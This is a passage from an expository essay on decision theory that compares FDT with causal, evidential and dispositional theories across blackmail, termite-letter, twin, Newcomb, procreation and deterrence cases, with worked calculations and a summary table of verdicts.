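Chance of a letter:      s + (1 − s) × e

Refusing is better if    s + (1 − s) × e < c/L
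```

If blackmailers who act on predictions never predict wrongly, refusing a demand for $1,000 is better only while fewer than one blackmailer in a thousand is indifferent to predictions. If their error rate is 0.09%, the limit falls to about one in ten thousand. At that error rate, with 1% of blackmailers indifferent, refusing would cost $10,891 on average, so FDT recommends paying.

A victim who can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart can treat them differently, because the blackmailer's type is then part of what she observes. She should pay the indifferent ones, because a disposition to refuse would not make them any less likely to blackmail her.

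If victims pay blackmailers who ignore predictions and refuse those who heed them, a blackmailer has a reason to become someone who ignores predictions. Such blackmailers may therefore be less rare than they seem, even though publication also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 in the original case.

### When the blackmailer also chooses a policy

So far, the way the blackmailer chooses victims has been fixed. Suppose instead that she chooses between threatening people regardless of her predictions and threatening only those she predicts will pay, and that her predictions are perfect. The victim chooses whether to pay if a letter comes.

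| | Victim's policy is to pay | Victim's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten regardless** | Victim loses $1,000, blackmailer gains $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |
| **Threaten only predicted payers** | Victim loses $1,000, blackmailer gains $1,000 | No letter, no loss |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side could gain by changing her own policy alone. This game has two in which nobody randomises:

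- The blackmailer threatens regardless and the victim pays. The victim would lose $999,000 more by refusing, and the blackmailer would gain nothing by becoming selective.
- The blackmailer threatens only predicted payers and the victim refuses. The victim would lose $1,000 by becoming a payer, and the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by threatening regardless.

If the blackmailer is selective and the victim pays, the victim would do better to refuse. If the blackmailer threatens regardless and the victim refuses, either could do better by changing alone, the victim by paying or the blackmailer by being selective.

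Threatening regardless is weakly dominated by being selective. It earns the blackmailer the same if the victim pays, and $1,000,000 less if the victim refuses. This supports the equilibrium in which the victim refuses and no letter comes only if the blackmailer's policy doesn't affect the victim's, because the comparison holds the victim's policy fixed. If the victim will learn the blackmailer's policy before settling her own, she will pay someone who threatens regardless and refuse someone who is selective, so the blackmailer earns $1,000 by threatening regardless instead of nothing by being selective.

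So each side gains by committing to a policy first, as long as the other finds out and responds. A blackmailer who commits first gets the victim's $1,000, and a victim who commits first keeps it. If each commits without seeing what the other has done, the blackmailer may threaten unconditionally while the victim refuses unconditionally, and both lose $1,000,000.

If the probability that the blackmailer threatens a refuser is above 0.1%, refusing costs more on average than paying. The threshold is the same for honest mistakes and indifferent blackmailers, because all three affect refusers only by changing a refuser's chance of getting a letter.

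FDT does not determine which player commits first. Yudkowsky and Soares note that choosing whole policies matters in some multi-agent problems, but they set those problems aside. In this game, the victim's graph has to show whether the blackmailer's policy depends on her procedure. She should refuse if it does, and pay if the blackmailer decided to threaten without considering how anyone would respond. A blackmailer who also follows FDT may draw a graph with the dependence reversed, and the theory has no general rule for deciding which graph is right.

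### Refusing one time in a thousand

The victim has better options if she can randomise in a way that the blackmailer can't foresee, for example with the truly random coin from the Damascus case. Suppose she would refuse one letter in a thousand and pay the rest:

```
Blackmailer's average result per letter:   0.999 × 1,000 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = −1
Victim's average loss per letter:          0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,999
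```

Blackmailing her now loses slightly on average, so a blackmailer who understands her policy and cares about their own average result leaves her alone. If one writes by mistake, she loses $1,999 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose if she always refused. Her policy is better than always paying as long as fewer than about half of the blackmailers who consider her would write anyway. For always refusing to be better than always paying, that share must be below one in a thousand.

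Much of what seems extreme in FDT's advice therefore comes from allowing the victim only two options. But randomising works this well only because publication hurts the blackmailer as much as the victim. If publication didn't hurt the blackmailer, the threat would be profitable at any refusal rate below 100%. Randomising also doesn't settle who goes first, because a victim who knows that a threat is coming regardless would still do better to pay every time.

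### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a setting in which both sides can settle their policies at the same time and still respond to each other. Each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by changing her program alone, because she would then face a defector and, with the payoffs of the twin case, get at most $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

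A causal decision theorist can endorse this result, because the text a player submits affects what the other program does. Twins in separate rooms cannot read each other, so the result gives them no causal reason to cooperate. The programs are closer to Gauthier's constrained maximisers, whose dispositions other people can see. Tennenholtz presents them as an exact form of the conditional move "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

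The identity test is fragile, though. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's program as cooperating only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one text would make both players defect. Later programs respond to what the opponent does instead of how its text is written. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one of them cooperates outright, and each program further out then cooperates too.

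A small chance of cooperating unconditionally would also help two constrained maximisers who expect each other to defect, because it gives their chain of expectations a starting point. Another program, FairBot, uses proof instead of simulation. Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* explains that FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that a theorem of mathematical logic ensures that two FairBots cooperate. A stricter program, PrudentBot, defects against opponents that always cooperate, but it and FairBot cooperate with each other. So two agents that can examine each other's reasoning do not have to reason identically to cooperate in a single encounter.

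Reading programs is much less helpful against blackmail. Tennenholtz proves that any outcome the players could bring about can be an equilibrium of the program game if it gives each player at least as much as the others can hold her down to. In the policy game, the victim can always limit her loss to $1,000 by paying, and the blackmailer can always avoid a loss by being selective. Any average payment from nothing to $1,000 is therefore possible in equilibrium. For example, both players could submit a program under which the victim pays half the time, for an average of $500. If the victim submitted a different program, the blackmailer's program would threaten her regardless, and if the blackmailer submitted a different one, the victim's program would refuse to pay.

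The two original equilibria also remain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that players can reproduce any equilibrium that involves no randomisation by submitting programs that always perform the same act, whatever they read. Resistance and submission are therefore both stable under mutual transparency, which favours neither.

### Commitment races

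Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when agents each try to commit to a policy before the others do. His "consequentialists" choose acts only by their expected consequences, and do not care whether someone's malicious behaviour created the options they now face. They want to commit as early as possible, but he warns that committing too early can be disastrous. In practice, he is concerned about artificial agents that can modify themselves.

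A blackmail victim who follows CDT or EDT fits this definition, because after the letter arrives she considers only what will follow from paying or refusing. An FDT agent fits it less well, since how the letter came about affects her choice, but she can still get into a race to commit first. If she would give way on learning that the blackmailer had committed first, being able to learn this is a disadvantage, because it makes the commitment worthwhile. That would contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never expect new information to make them worse off. She can avoid the disadvantage only by refusing whatever she learns, and then she loses $1,000,000 if the blackmailer has reasoned the same way about her.

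In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but does not find the usual arguments for expecting this compelling. The policy game supports this doubt, because both sides can understand the game perfectly, agree that a clash would be the worst outcome, and still disagree about who should give way.

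### Threats and offers

FDT agents who refused every demand for money would die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The driver and the blackmailer both make someone choose between losing $1,000 and losing the equivalent of $1,000,000. FDT recommends paying the driver because she would leave the agent behind if she expected a refusal.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because the driver occasionally misjudges him and leaves him behind. One who would not pay loses $990,000 on average. A reputation for refusing to pay keeps a selective blackmailer away, but it also drives away people who have something to offer.

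This suggests a way to tell threats from offers. A demand is an offer if it leaves the recipient better off than if the other person had expected a refusal and acted accordingly, and a threat if it leaves the recipient worse off, however it is worded. Suppose the driver rescues people for free if she thinks they would never pay, but threatens to abandon those she thinks would give in. Her demand is now a threat, and FDT recommends refusing it if she predicts accurately enough.

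Gauthier distinguishes the two from the perspective of the person making the commitment, whereas this test concerns the person who receives the demand. If blackmailers would act the same way whatever response they expected, their demands do not count as threats by this test, although most people would consider them the clearest threats of all. FDT can advise paying these blackmailers without using the word "threat", but anyone who wants a rule of never giving in to threats needs another definition.

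### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, known as XOR blackmail, which separates EDT from FDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

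1. The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". The case involves no threat, because the predictor does not influence the termites and does nothing to a homeowner who refuses to pay.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
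|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **She would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, paying is worth −1,000 under EDT, because it would be evidence that the house is sound. Refusing is worth −1,000,000, because it would be evidence of termites. So an evidential agent pays, and anyone who can arrange for paying to be good news in this way can take money from her.

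The tickle defence is the standard reply to the smoking lesion from supporters of EDT. An agent who notices her desire to smoke already has whatever evidence smoking would give her about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence does not help in the termite case. Even if the homeowner knows her mind perfectly, the letter still links her act to the state of her house. On their formulation, EDT recommends paying unless she is already certain that she won't.

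CDT recommends refusing. Whatever the chance of termites now is, paying would not change it and would cost her $1,000. FDT also recommends refusing, but on the basis of a different comparison. Let *t* be the chance of termites before any letter arrives:

```
Average cost if the output is "pay":      t × 1,000,000 + (1 − t) × 1,000
Average cost if the output is "refuse":   t × 1,000,000

Saved by refusing:                        (1 − t) × 1,000
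```

If *t* is 1%, an agent who pays when the letter comes loses $10,990 on average, while one who refuses loses $10,000. The output affects whether a letter comes, but not whether there are termites.

CDT and FDT disagree about what would have happened if a homeowner who has termites and refused to pay had paid instead. According to CDT, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been another $1,000 poorer. This implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen that she would pay and would not have sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's answer indicates why it goes wrong in other cases. It does no harm here, because she would have had termites either way.

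Prediction errors also affect the termite letter differently from ordinary blackmail. Suppose the predictor misjudges people 1% of the time. A homeowner who would pay then sometimes gets the letter when she has termites and loses $1,000 on top of the damage, while one who would refuse loses money only to termites. Under FDT, refusing is therefore better at every error rate, with no threshold like the one for the mechanical blackmailer. With *t* at 1%, an evidential agent who has the letter still pays, because she values paying at about −$1,102 and refusing at −$500,000.

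Among everyone who has heard the rumour, payers have termites just as often as refusers, and they also lose money to the infallible predictor. An evidential agent could point out that, among people who receive letters, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This difference arises because the predictor sends letters only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses have termites.

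Dispositional theories agree with CDT and FDT here. Gauthier's view of the 1980s favours refusing because a disposition to pay doesn't affect whether the house has termites, but brings letters whenever the house is sound. His 1994 view also favours refusing, because a homeowner who has made no commitment should do what will make her life go best from now on. Both versions of Meacham's theory recommend refusing, since by the homeowner's initial credences a strategy of paying costs an extra (1 − *t*) × $1,000. An evidential theory can therefore avoid the mistake of recommending payment by using the credences she had before the letter came, without any appeal to shared functions. Fisher's theory also recommends refusing, wherever the critical point falls. If it falls before the prediction, a disposition to pay would bring unwanted letters, and if it falls after, the disposition could only cost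 her the $1,000.

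## Where the dispositional and functional theories disagree

Dispositional theories and FDT both advise against paying when the termite letter arrives, and most of them advise refusing a blackmailer who predicts accurately. They disagree when something matches the agent's choice but her character did not cause the match. For example, another person may happen to reason as she does, or someone may have predicted her choice before she was born.

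### What the agent supposes

In Fisher's theory, an agent supposes that she has had a different disposition since the critical point, the moment from which Fisher counts a disposition's effects. She could easily have had a different one. People who study her character would then respond differently, but everything before the critical point would be the same.

Under FDT, an agent supposes that her decision function has a different output, which is impossible. Everything that depends on the function changes under this supposition, including events that nothing about her could have caused.

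Two other suppositions fall between these. One is Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who does A. This involves no critical point, but it leaves open what else would be different, such as whether a stranger who reasons like her would also have defected if she had been the kind of agent who defects. On a causal reading he would not, and the advice is close to Fisher's, while on an evidential reading he probably would, and the advice is close to that of Meacham's evidential version. Schwarz offers the suggestion as a question about FDT and does not choose between the readings.

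The other is the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′ and reject. In it, the agent imagines using a different decision function. She considers a set of functions that does not include her own, and does what the best of them would do.

If the agent imagines running a one-boxing function in Newcomb's problem but keeps the forecast of her actual function fixed, box B is exactly as likely to be full as before, so she still expects $1,000 more from a two-boxing function. FDT′ would then give the same advice as CDT. She could avoid this by also changing the forecast, but that brings back the impossible supposition.

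| Supposition | Possible? | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have had a different disposition since the critical point" (Fisher) | Yes | Whatever the disposition causes |
| "I am the kind of agent who does A" (Schwarz's suggestion) | Yes | Depends on whether the reading is causal or evidential |
| "I run a different function" (FDT′) | Yes | The effects of running it, but not earlier forecasts of the actual function |
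| "My function has a different output" (FDT) | No | Everything that depends on the function |

### Intervening on an act or on a rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this kind of comparison precise. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, such as the agent's act or the prediction. A mechanised causal graph adds a variable for the mechanism behind each event. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to every observation and is therefore a policy. In simplified form, the graph for Newcomb's problem is:

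```
her decision rule ──→ her act ─────→ her payoff
                 └──→ prediction ──→ her payoff
```

With *D* for her act, *R* for her decision rule, *U* for her payoff and *x* for what she has observed, the theories maximise:

```
EDT:              E( U | D = d, Obs = x )
CDT:              E( U | do(D = d), Obs = x )
Updateless CDT:   E( U | do(R = r) )    in a graph of physical causes
FDT:              E( U | do(R = r) )    in a graph of logical dependence
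```

A causal agent intervenes on her act. This cuts the arrow from her rule to her act, so the prediction stays as it was. Under "updateless" CDT, she intervenes on the rule instead and ignores what she has observed. The prediction then changes, and she takes one box even when she can see that both are full. FDT has the same formula but a different graph. (Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose a single output for her current observation, which MacDermott and colleagues simplify to choosing the whole rule.)

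Updateless CDT is the closest of these to the dispositional theories, especially the causal version of Meacham's. Fisher's theory adds a condition about timing, since an arrow leads from the agent's disposition to the prediction only if the predictor makes the prediction after the critical point.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that even when an agent chooses a whole rule, the best rule is to take both boxes if the agent takes it as given that box B is full. They cite Gauthier's 1994 paper and Meacham's as proposals to select policies. The description fits Meacham's better, because under Gauthier's test an agent decides whether to keep a commitment using everything she knows when she acts, including that a blackmail letter has arrived.

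The graphs also show why the prediction has to be about a rule. Suppose the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take one box, and the agent's rule is to take one box only if B is empty. Whichever choice she predicts, she will be wrong. Meacham excludes such rules by stipulation. Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general principle that accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule rather than the agent's act.

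### Twins with and without a shared origin

In the version of the twin case that MacDermott and colleagues use, both players run identical source code. They draw it in two ways:

```
Physical:   source code ──→ her rule ──→ her act
                       └──→ his rule ──→ his act

Logical:    her rule ──→ her act
                    └──→ his rule ──→ his act
```

Intervening on her rule in the physical graph changes what her copy of the code compiles into but not his, while the same intervention in the logical graph changes what every copy compiles into. Updateless CDT therefore recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating, even though updateless CDT recommends one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

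In their causal form, Fisher's and Meacham's theories both support cooperating with a twin copied from the agent and defecting against one who merely happens to be like her. The physical graph adds a third case, in which the likeness is not accidental but neither player caused it. Applied strictly, the theories' definitions support defecting in this case, because a change in the agent's character after the copying would not have affected the twin.

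In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the dispositional theories' advice can depend on a puzzle about personal identity that has no bearing on anyone's payoff. Suppose someone duplicates a person overnight, and the two resulting people play the game in the morning. If each of them counts yesterday's person as an earlier stage of herself, then her disposition yesterday caused the dispositions of both, and each should cooperate. If only one of them is really the earlier person, the other had no disposition yesterday and so loses her reason to cooperate. FDT recommends cooperating either way.

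Everyone's later selves are twins of the copied kind. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a day at the gym at $1,000, and who must go a few dozen times to get fit. Under CDT, they argue, she stays at home because today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. Under FDT she goes because next week's decision will be relevantly the same as this week's. Fisher's theory should give the same result as FDT for a different reason, since a disposition to go persists and causes the later visits.

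As an example of twins without a shared origin, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If members of these species played the prisoner's dilemma without any contact, two followers of Fisher's theory would both defect and get $1,000 each, while two followers of FDT who were confident of their likeness would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Besides sharing a theory, the FDT players would need to be in closely matching situations, because FDT's output also depends on the agent's beliefs, model of the situation and values.

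In the comments on his post, Schwarz gives a more ordinary example, adapted from a reader's about autopilots. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and draw the same conclusions, but cosmic rays occasionally impair one of them, and if that happens they should divert to the nearest airport. One pilot's vote makes a difference only when the other two disagree, and they disagree only if somebody is impaired. So CDT seems to favour voting to divert, and the plane would divert on every flight, even though the pilots are nearly always healthy. EDT favours voting to carry on. Schwarz finds the case perplexing because it looks like a version of Newcomb's problem that someone could set up fairly easily.

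FDT also favours carrying on if the pilots' votes depend on the same reasoning. If the pilots learned to fly separately, Fisher's theory gives the same advice as CDT, because one pilot's disposition has no effect on the others. If a pilot trained the other two, it may give her the same advice as FDT. It's hard to believe that how the pilots ought to vote depends on who trained them, which counts in favour of FDT here.

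### Forecasts made before the agent existed

Suppose that a billion years ago, a predictor examined the state of the universe, worked out how the agent would decide, and filled box B or left it empty accordingly. If *p* is the chance that the box is full, the agent's disposition cannot affect *p*, so a disposition to one-box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and a disposition to two-box is worth $1,000 more. Fisher's theory therefore seems to recommend taking both boxes. Under FDT, the predictor's calculation depends on the same function as the agent's choice, so she should take one box, just as she should if the predictor had made the forecast yesterday.

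Gary Drescher raised this case against Fisher's theory in an online discussion, and Yudkowsky took up the objection. A defender of Fisher replied that they had misplaced the critical point. Fisher says that in Newcomb's problem the critical point has to come before anyone determines the contents of the opaque box, so in this case it should come before the ancient forecast. The physical system that would eventually produce the agent already had dispositions then, and these caused hers. Critics answered that Fisher gives only informal guidance on where to put the critical point, and doubted that it could come before the agent existed.

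Fisher's writing supports both sides. He wants the critical point to come before the prediction, but he also says there is no natural opportunity to shape an agent's dispositions before she is conceived.

Moving the critical point back would also create a problem with the smoking lesion. Fisher's theory recommends smoking because an agent who became an abstainer would still have any lesion she already had. But if the lesion is congenital and the critical point comes before her conception, she has to suppose that the earlier state of the world was disposed to produce an abstainer. Such a world would probably have been less likely to give her the lesion, so the theory might recommend abstaining, as a simple application of EDT does. To recommend both one-boxing and smoking, Fisher needs to place the critical point before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and after the lesion in the smoking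 case, which would require a rule that distinguishes predictors from lesions. FDT already distinguishes them by whether they depend on the agent's decision function.

The defender of Fisher thought such early forecasts matter little in practice. He also saw an advantage in ignoring everything before a certain time, because an agent with limited resources can't search all of space and time for processes that correlate with her own. This is a fair point about usefulness, but FDT doesn't require an exhaustive search in these cases, because the agent already knows about the predictor or the twin.

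Yudkowsky objected more generally that someone who picks the best disposition must use some decision theory to pick it. If that theory is CDT, she will disregard any forecast made before the critical point. If it already recommends one-boxing, she doesn't need to consider dispositions. This objection has less force if Fisher's theory is a standard for judging whether acts are rational, rather than a procedure for agents to follow. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends the theory by appealing to what people need a notion of rationality for, which fits a standard better than a procedure.

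### When a commitment has failed

If a blackmailer mistakenly writes to someone who has committed herself to refusing, she should pay according to Gauthier's 1994 test and refuse according to FDT, as long as the blackmailer makes this mistake less than 0.1% of the time. The advice reverses in a slightly different case, so FDT does not always favor refusal more than Gauthier's test does.

Suppose a victim's policy of refusing all blackmailers has saved her from 1,499 accurate predictors who would each have taken $1,000. She now receives a letter from a blackmailer she knows to be a poor predictor, who wrongly expects payment from 1% of refusers. Nobody will learn what she does. Under Gauthier's test, keeping the policy costs her $1,000,000, while never having had it would have cost her $1,500,000, including this demand. The policy passes, so she should refuse. Under FDT, she chooses only how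 to respond to a letter from this sort of blackmailer. Refusing costs $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, or $10,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000, so she should pay.

| | Accurate blackmailer (0.09% errors), one commitment to refuse | Poor predictor (1% errors), long and profitable policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauthier's 1994 test** | Pay | Refuse |
| **FDT** | Refuse | Pay |

Gauthier's test counts her past savings because it measures how well the commitment has served her. FDT gives them no weight because her response to a poor predictor had no influence on the accurate ones. FDT looks more reasonable here, since she could have adopted a policy with an exception for poor predictors and kept all her savings.

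FDT looks less attractive when it is applied to nuclear deterrence, because it seems to imply the view that Gauthier gave up, that a leader should retaliate after her threat has failed. Take the earlier values of 1 for no attack, 0.6 for an attack without retaliation and 0 for an attack with it. Suppose the rival, who can read the leader's character, attacks with a probability of 20% if she would hold back and 5% if she would retaliate:

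```
Hold back if attacked:    0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.92
Retaliate if attacked:    0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0   = 0.95
```

If the rival's decision depends on her procedure in this way, she should retaliate under FDT even after the missiles have landed. Fisher's theory and both versions of Meacham's give the same advice, provided the rival reads her after those theories' starting points. A leader who cares about harm should doubt that any rival is so responsive, and small changes in these numbers would reverse the advice, but neither point helps a defender of FDT with a case that stipulates the numbers. Anyone who rejects Gauthier's older theory because of its advice about retaliation has the same reason to reject FDT.

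### Partners who are not copies

Two people can cooperate without being alike if each can tell what the other is going to do. Suppose a stranger reads the agent's character before both of them choose. He cooperates with probability *a* if her procedure outputs "cooperate" and with probability *b* if it outputs "defect". With the payoffs of the twin case:

```
Cooperate:  a × 1,000,000
Defect:     b × 1,001,000 + (1 − b) × 1,000  =  b × 1,000,000 + 1,000

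Cooperating is better if    a − b > 0.001
```

FDT recommends that she cooperate if her output raises the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fisher's theory has the same threshold if the other player reads her after the critical point, because her disposition then causes his response.

Gauthier's constrained maximiser considers how likely the other player is to cooperate, but not how much this depends on her. If the other player always cooperates, *a* and *b* are both 1, so an FDT agent defects and collects an extra $1,000, while a constrained maximiser cooperates. Similarly, PrudentBot defects against a player who always cooperates, while FairBot cooperates.

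This is also awkward for Gauthier's criterion. A person who made an exception for unconditional cooperators would gain $1,000 from each of them and lose nothing if constrained maximisers still cooperated with her. Constrained maximisation would then not be the best disposition by his own standard. He could reply that people who saw her exploiting the trusting would stop trusting her, but people may not react that way everywhere.

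Gauthier's 1994 theory rules out an unconditional promise to a partner who is only 80% likely to cooperate first, because the agent would have to keep the promise even if the partner defected. With the payoffs of the twin case, the promise has an expected value of 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, compared with $1,000 if both defect.

MacIntosh points out that such a promise looks like an assurance but has the structure of a threat. Gauthier's 1984 theory still recommends keeping it, and FDT again recommends the same. The 80% chance depended on what her decision procedure would output on seeing him defect, so under FDT she should cooperate even though she can see that he has defected.

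### Procreation

Schwarz gives a case in which FDT takes account of a choice the agent's father made. The agent is certain that having a child would make her life miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance she would not exist. Schwarz concludes that under FDT the agent should have a child.

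Let *g* be the value of her life without a child, *m* its value with one, and 0 the value of never having existed. Let *q* be the chance that her father's choice came from the same function with the same input. If it did not, assume she exists anyway:

```
Output "have a child":          m
Output "do not have a child":   (1 − q) × g

Having a child is better if     q > (g − m)/g
```

If *g* is 100 and *m* is 60, she should have a child when *q* is above 40%. But nothing she does now can change the fact that she exists. Under CDT and EDT, she should not have a child. The same is true under Fisher's theory, because none of her dispositions influenced her father.

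FDT advises the daughter to have a child because it combines logical dependence with ignoring the observation that she exists. MacDermott and colleagues describe two theories that each have only one of these features, and neither recommends having a child. Under updateless CDT, she ignores the observation, but changing her rule has no physical effect on her father's choice. Under their "updateful" version of FDT, changing her act does affect his choice, but she takes what she has observed as given, including her existence. The combination of both features also leads FDT agents to refuse a blackmailer who made his forecast before they existed.

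Readers of Schwarz's post have tried to show that the case is incoherent. One pointed out in 2019 that if every ancestor followed FDT and faced the same choice, there must have been a first ancestor who did not owe his existence to such a choice. That ancestor would have had no children, so the family would never have begun. Schwarz answered that he had not meant his cases to be deterministic. Another reader argued in 2022 that the father's reasons must have differed from his child's, so the two choices are not connected in the way FDT requires. Schwarz replied that the agent only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and asked for a proper application of FDT.

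The formula for FDT partly settles this. Its input includes everything the agent believes, such as her belief about why her father had a child. Her father's input was the same only if he had the same belief about his own father. This can be true of many generations in a row, though not of the first, so the case is coherent. But *q* has to cover the father's beliefs as well as his options, so it will usually be smaller than Schwarz's description suggests. If the agent is confident that her father had the same beliefs and options as she does, Schwarz is right about what FDT recommends.

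Another reply from 2022 is that the case compares the theories unfairly, because declining to have a child leads to a good life for a CDT agent and to no life at all for an FDT agent. But if both agents' fathers follow FDT, both fathers have a child, and the CDT agent has a life worth 100 while the FDT agent has one worth 60. The reply works only if children inherit their fathers' theory. In that case, the CDT agent's father would have followed CDT and had no child, so there would usually be no CDT agent to compare.

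A reader's example about a dog walker, which Schwarz restates in the comments, makes the same point without putting anyone's existence in doubt. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him pay. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT would recommend giving her the $9 on Friday, and that this amused her so much that she paid him in full. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10.

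Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, because returning it leaves him with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10. Alice did not need to know anything about Fred, not even whether he follows FDT. None of his dispositions influenced what she paid him, so by Fisher's definition he should keep the money. FDT therefore gives its followers a reason to care how other people respond to FDT, even people who know nothing about them. In this example, that reason seems much weaker than Fred's reason to keep the $9 already in his pocket.

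### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that a Newcomb predictor is right 99% of the time. Unless a row indicates otherwise, it also assumes that predictors and rivals study the agent after each theory's starting point and that she has made no commitments. In the first row, the twins expect each other to cooperate if their dispositions allow it. The nuclear deterrence, unreliable partner and Procreation cases use the numbers given above, with *q* above 40%.

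| Case | CDT | EDT | Gauthier 1986 | Gauthier 1994 | Fisher | Meacham, causal | Meacham, evidential | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin copied from the agent | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twin of independent origin | Defect | Cooperate | Undetermined | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb, opaque box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
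| Newcomb, opaque box, forecast before birth | Two-box | One-box | Undetermined | Two-box | Undetermined | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Accurate blackmailer, after one commitment to refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Poor predictor, after a profitable policy of refusing | Pay | Pay | Undetermined | Refuse | Undetermined | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Nuclear attack despite a threat | Hold back | Hold back | Retaliate | Hold back | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate |
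| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Partner who always cooperates | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Partner with an 80% chance of cooperating, who has defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Procreation | No child | No child | No child | No child | No child | No child | Undetermined | Child |
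| Alice's request for $9 | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | Undetermined | Return it |

The verdicts of CDT, EDT and FDT on twins, Newcomb's problem, accurate blackmail and the termite letter come from the literature. FDT's verdicts on Procreation and Alice's request come from Schwarz. Gauthier and MacIntosh discuss how Gauthier's two theories apply to deterrence and to the unreliable partner. Most of the other entries come from applying each theory's definition to cases its proponents did not discuss.

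Gauthier's 1986 criterion leaves two cells open because he does not specify whether what an agent "can expect" from a disposition includes outcomes that the disposition indicates but does not cause. Fisher's verdict on the early forecast depends on the disputed critical point. Neither of them specifies how finely to divide dispositions, which matters in the case of the poor predictor, where refusing everyone is better than paying everyone but refusing only accurate blackmailers is better still. For Meacham's evidential version, the verdict on Procreation depends on whether the agent's initial credences already include her own existence, and the verdict on Alice's request depends on how strongly Fred initially expects his choices to match FDT's recommendations.

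## Whether a profitable disposition makes the act rational

When a blackmailer wrongly expects payment, or a rival attacks in spite of a threat, dispositional theories and FDT can tell the agent to do something that she knows will leave her worse off. To defend this advice, a dispositional theorist needs an inference from the disposition to the act:

1. It is rational for the agent to have a certain disposition, because she can expect to do best with it.
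2. The act comes from that disposition.
3. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
4. So the act is rational.

FDT depends on a similar inference about outputs. When a letter comes, the best output for the victim's procedure is "refuse", and refusing carries out that output, so refusing is rational. Causal decision theorists can often grant that the disposition or output is a good one to have, but they deny that this makes the act rational.

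### Parfit's drug

Parfit attacked premise 3 in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example he later called Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug but irrational to do these things.

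Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are rational on any theory, because they are useful in convincing the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The beatings and the burning now achieve nothing, but they still come from a state it was best for the man to be in. By premise 3, they are rational, even if he does them because he believes they are irrational.

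This is a serious problem for a theory that judges a disposition as a whole, since the only available disposition that made the man immune to threats also led to the beatings. FDT avoids the problem by judging each output separately. The robber leaves because the man would ignore threats, and no benefit depends on his procedure also making him burn his manuscripts.

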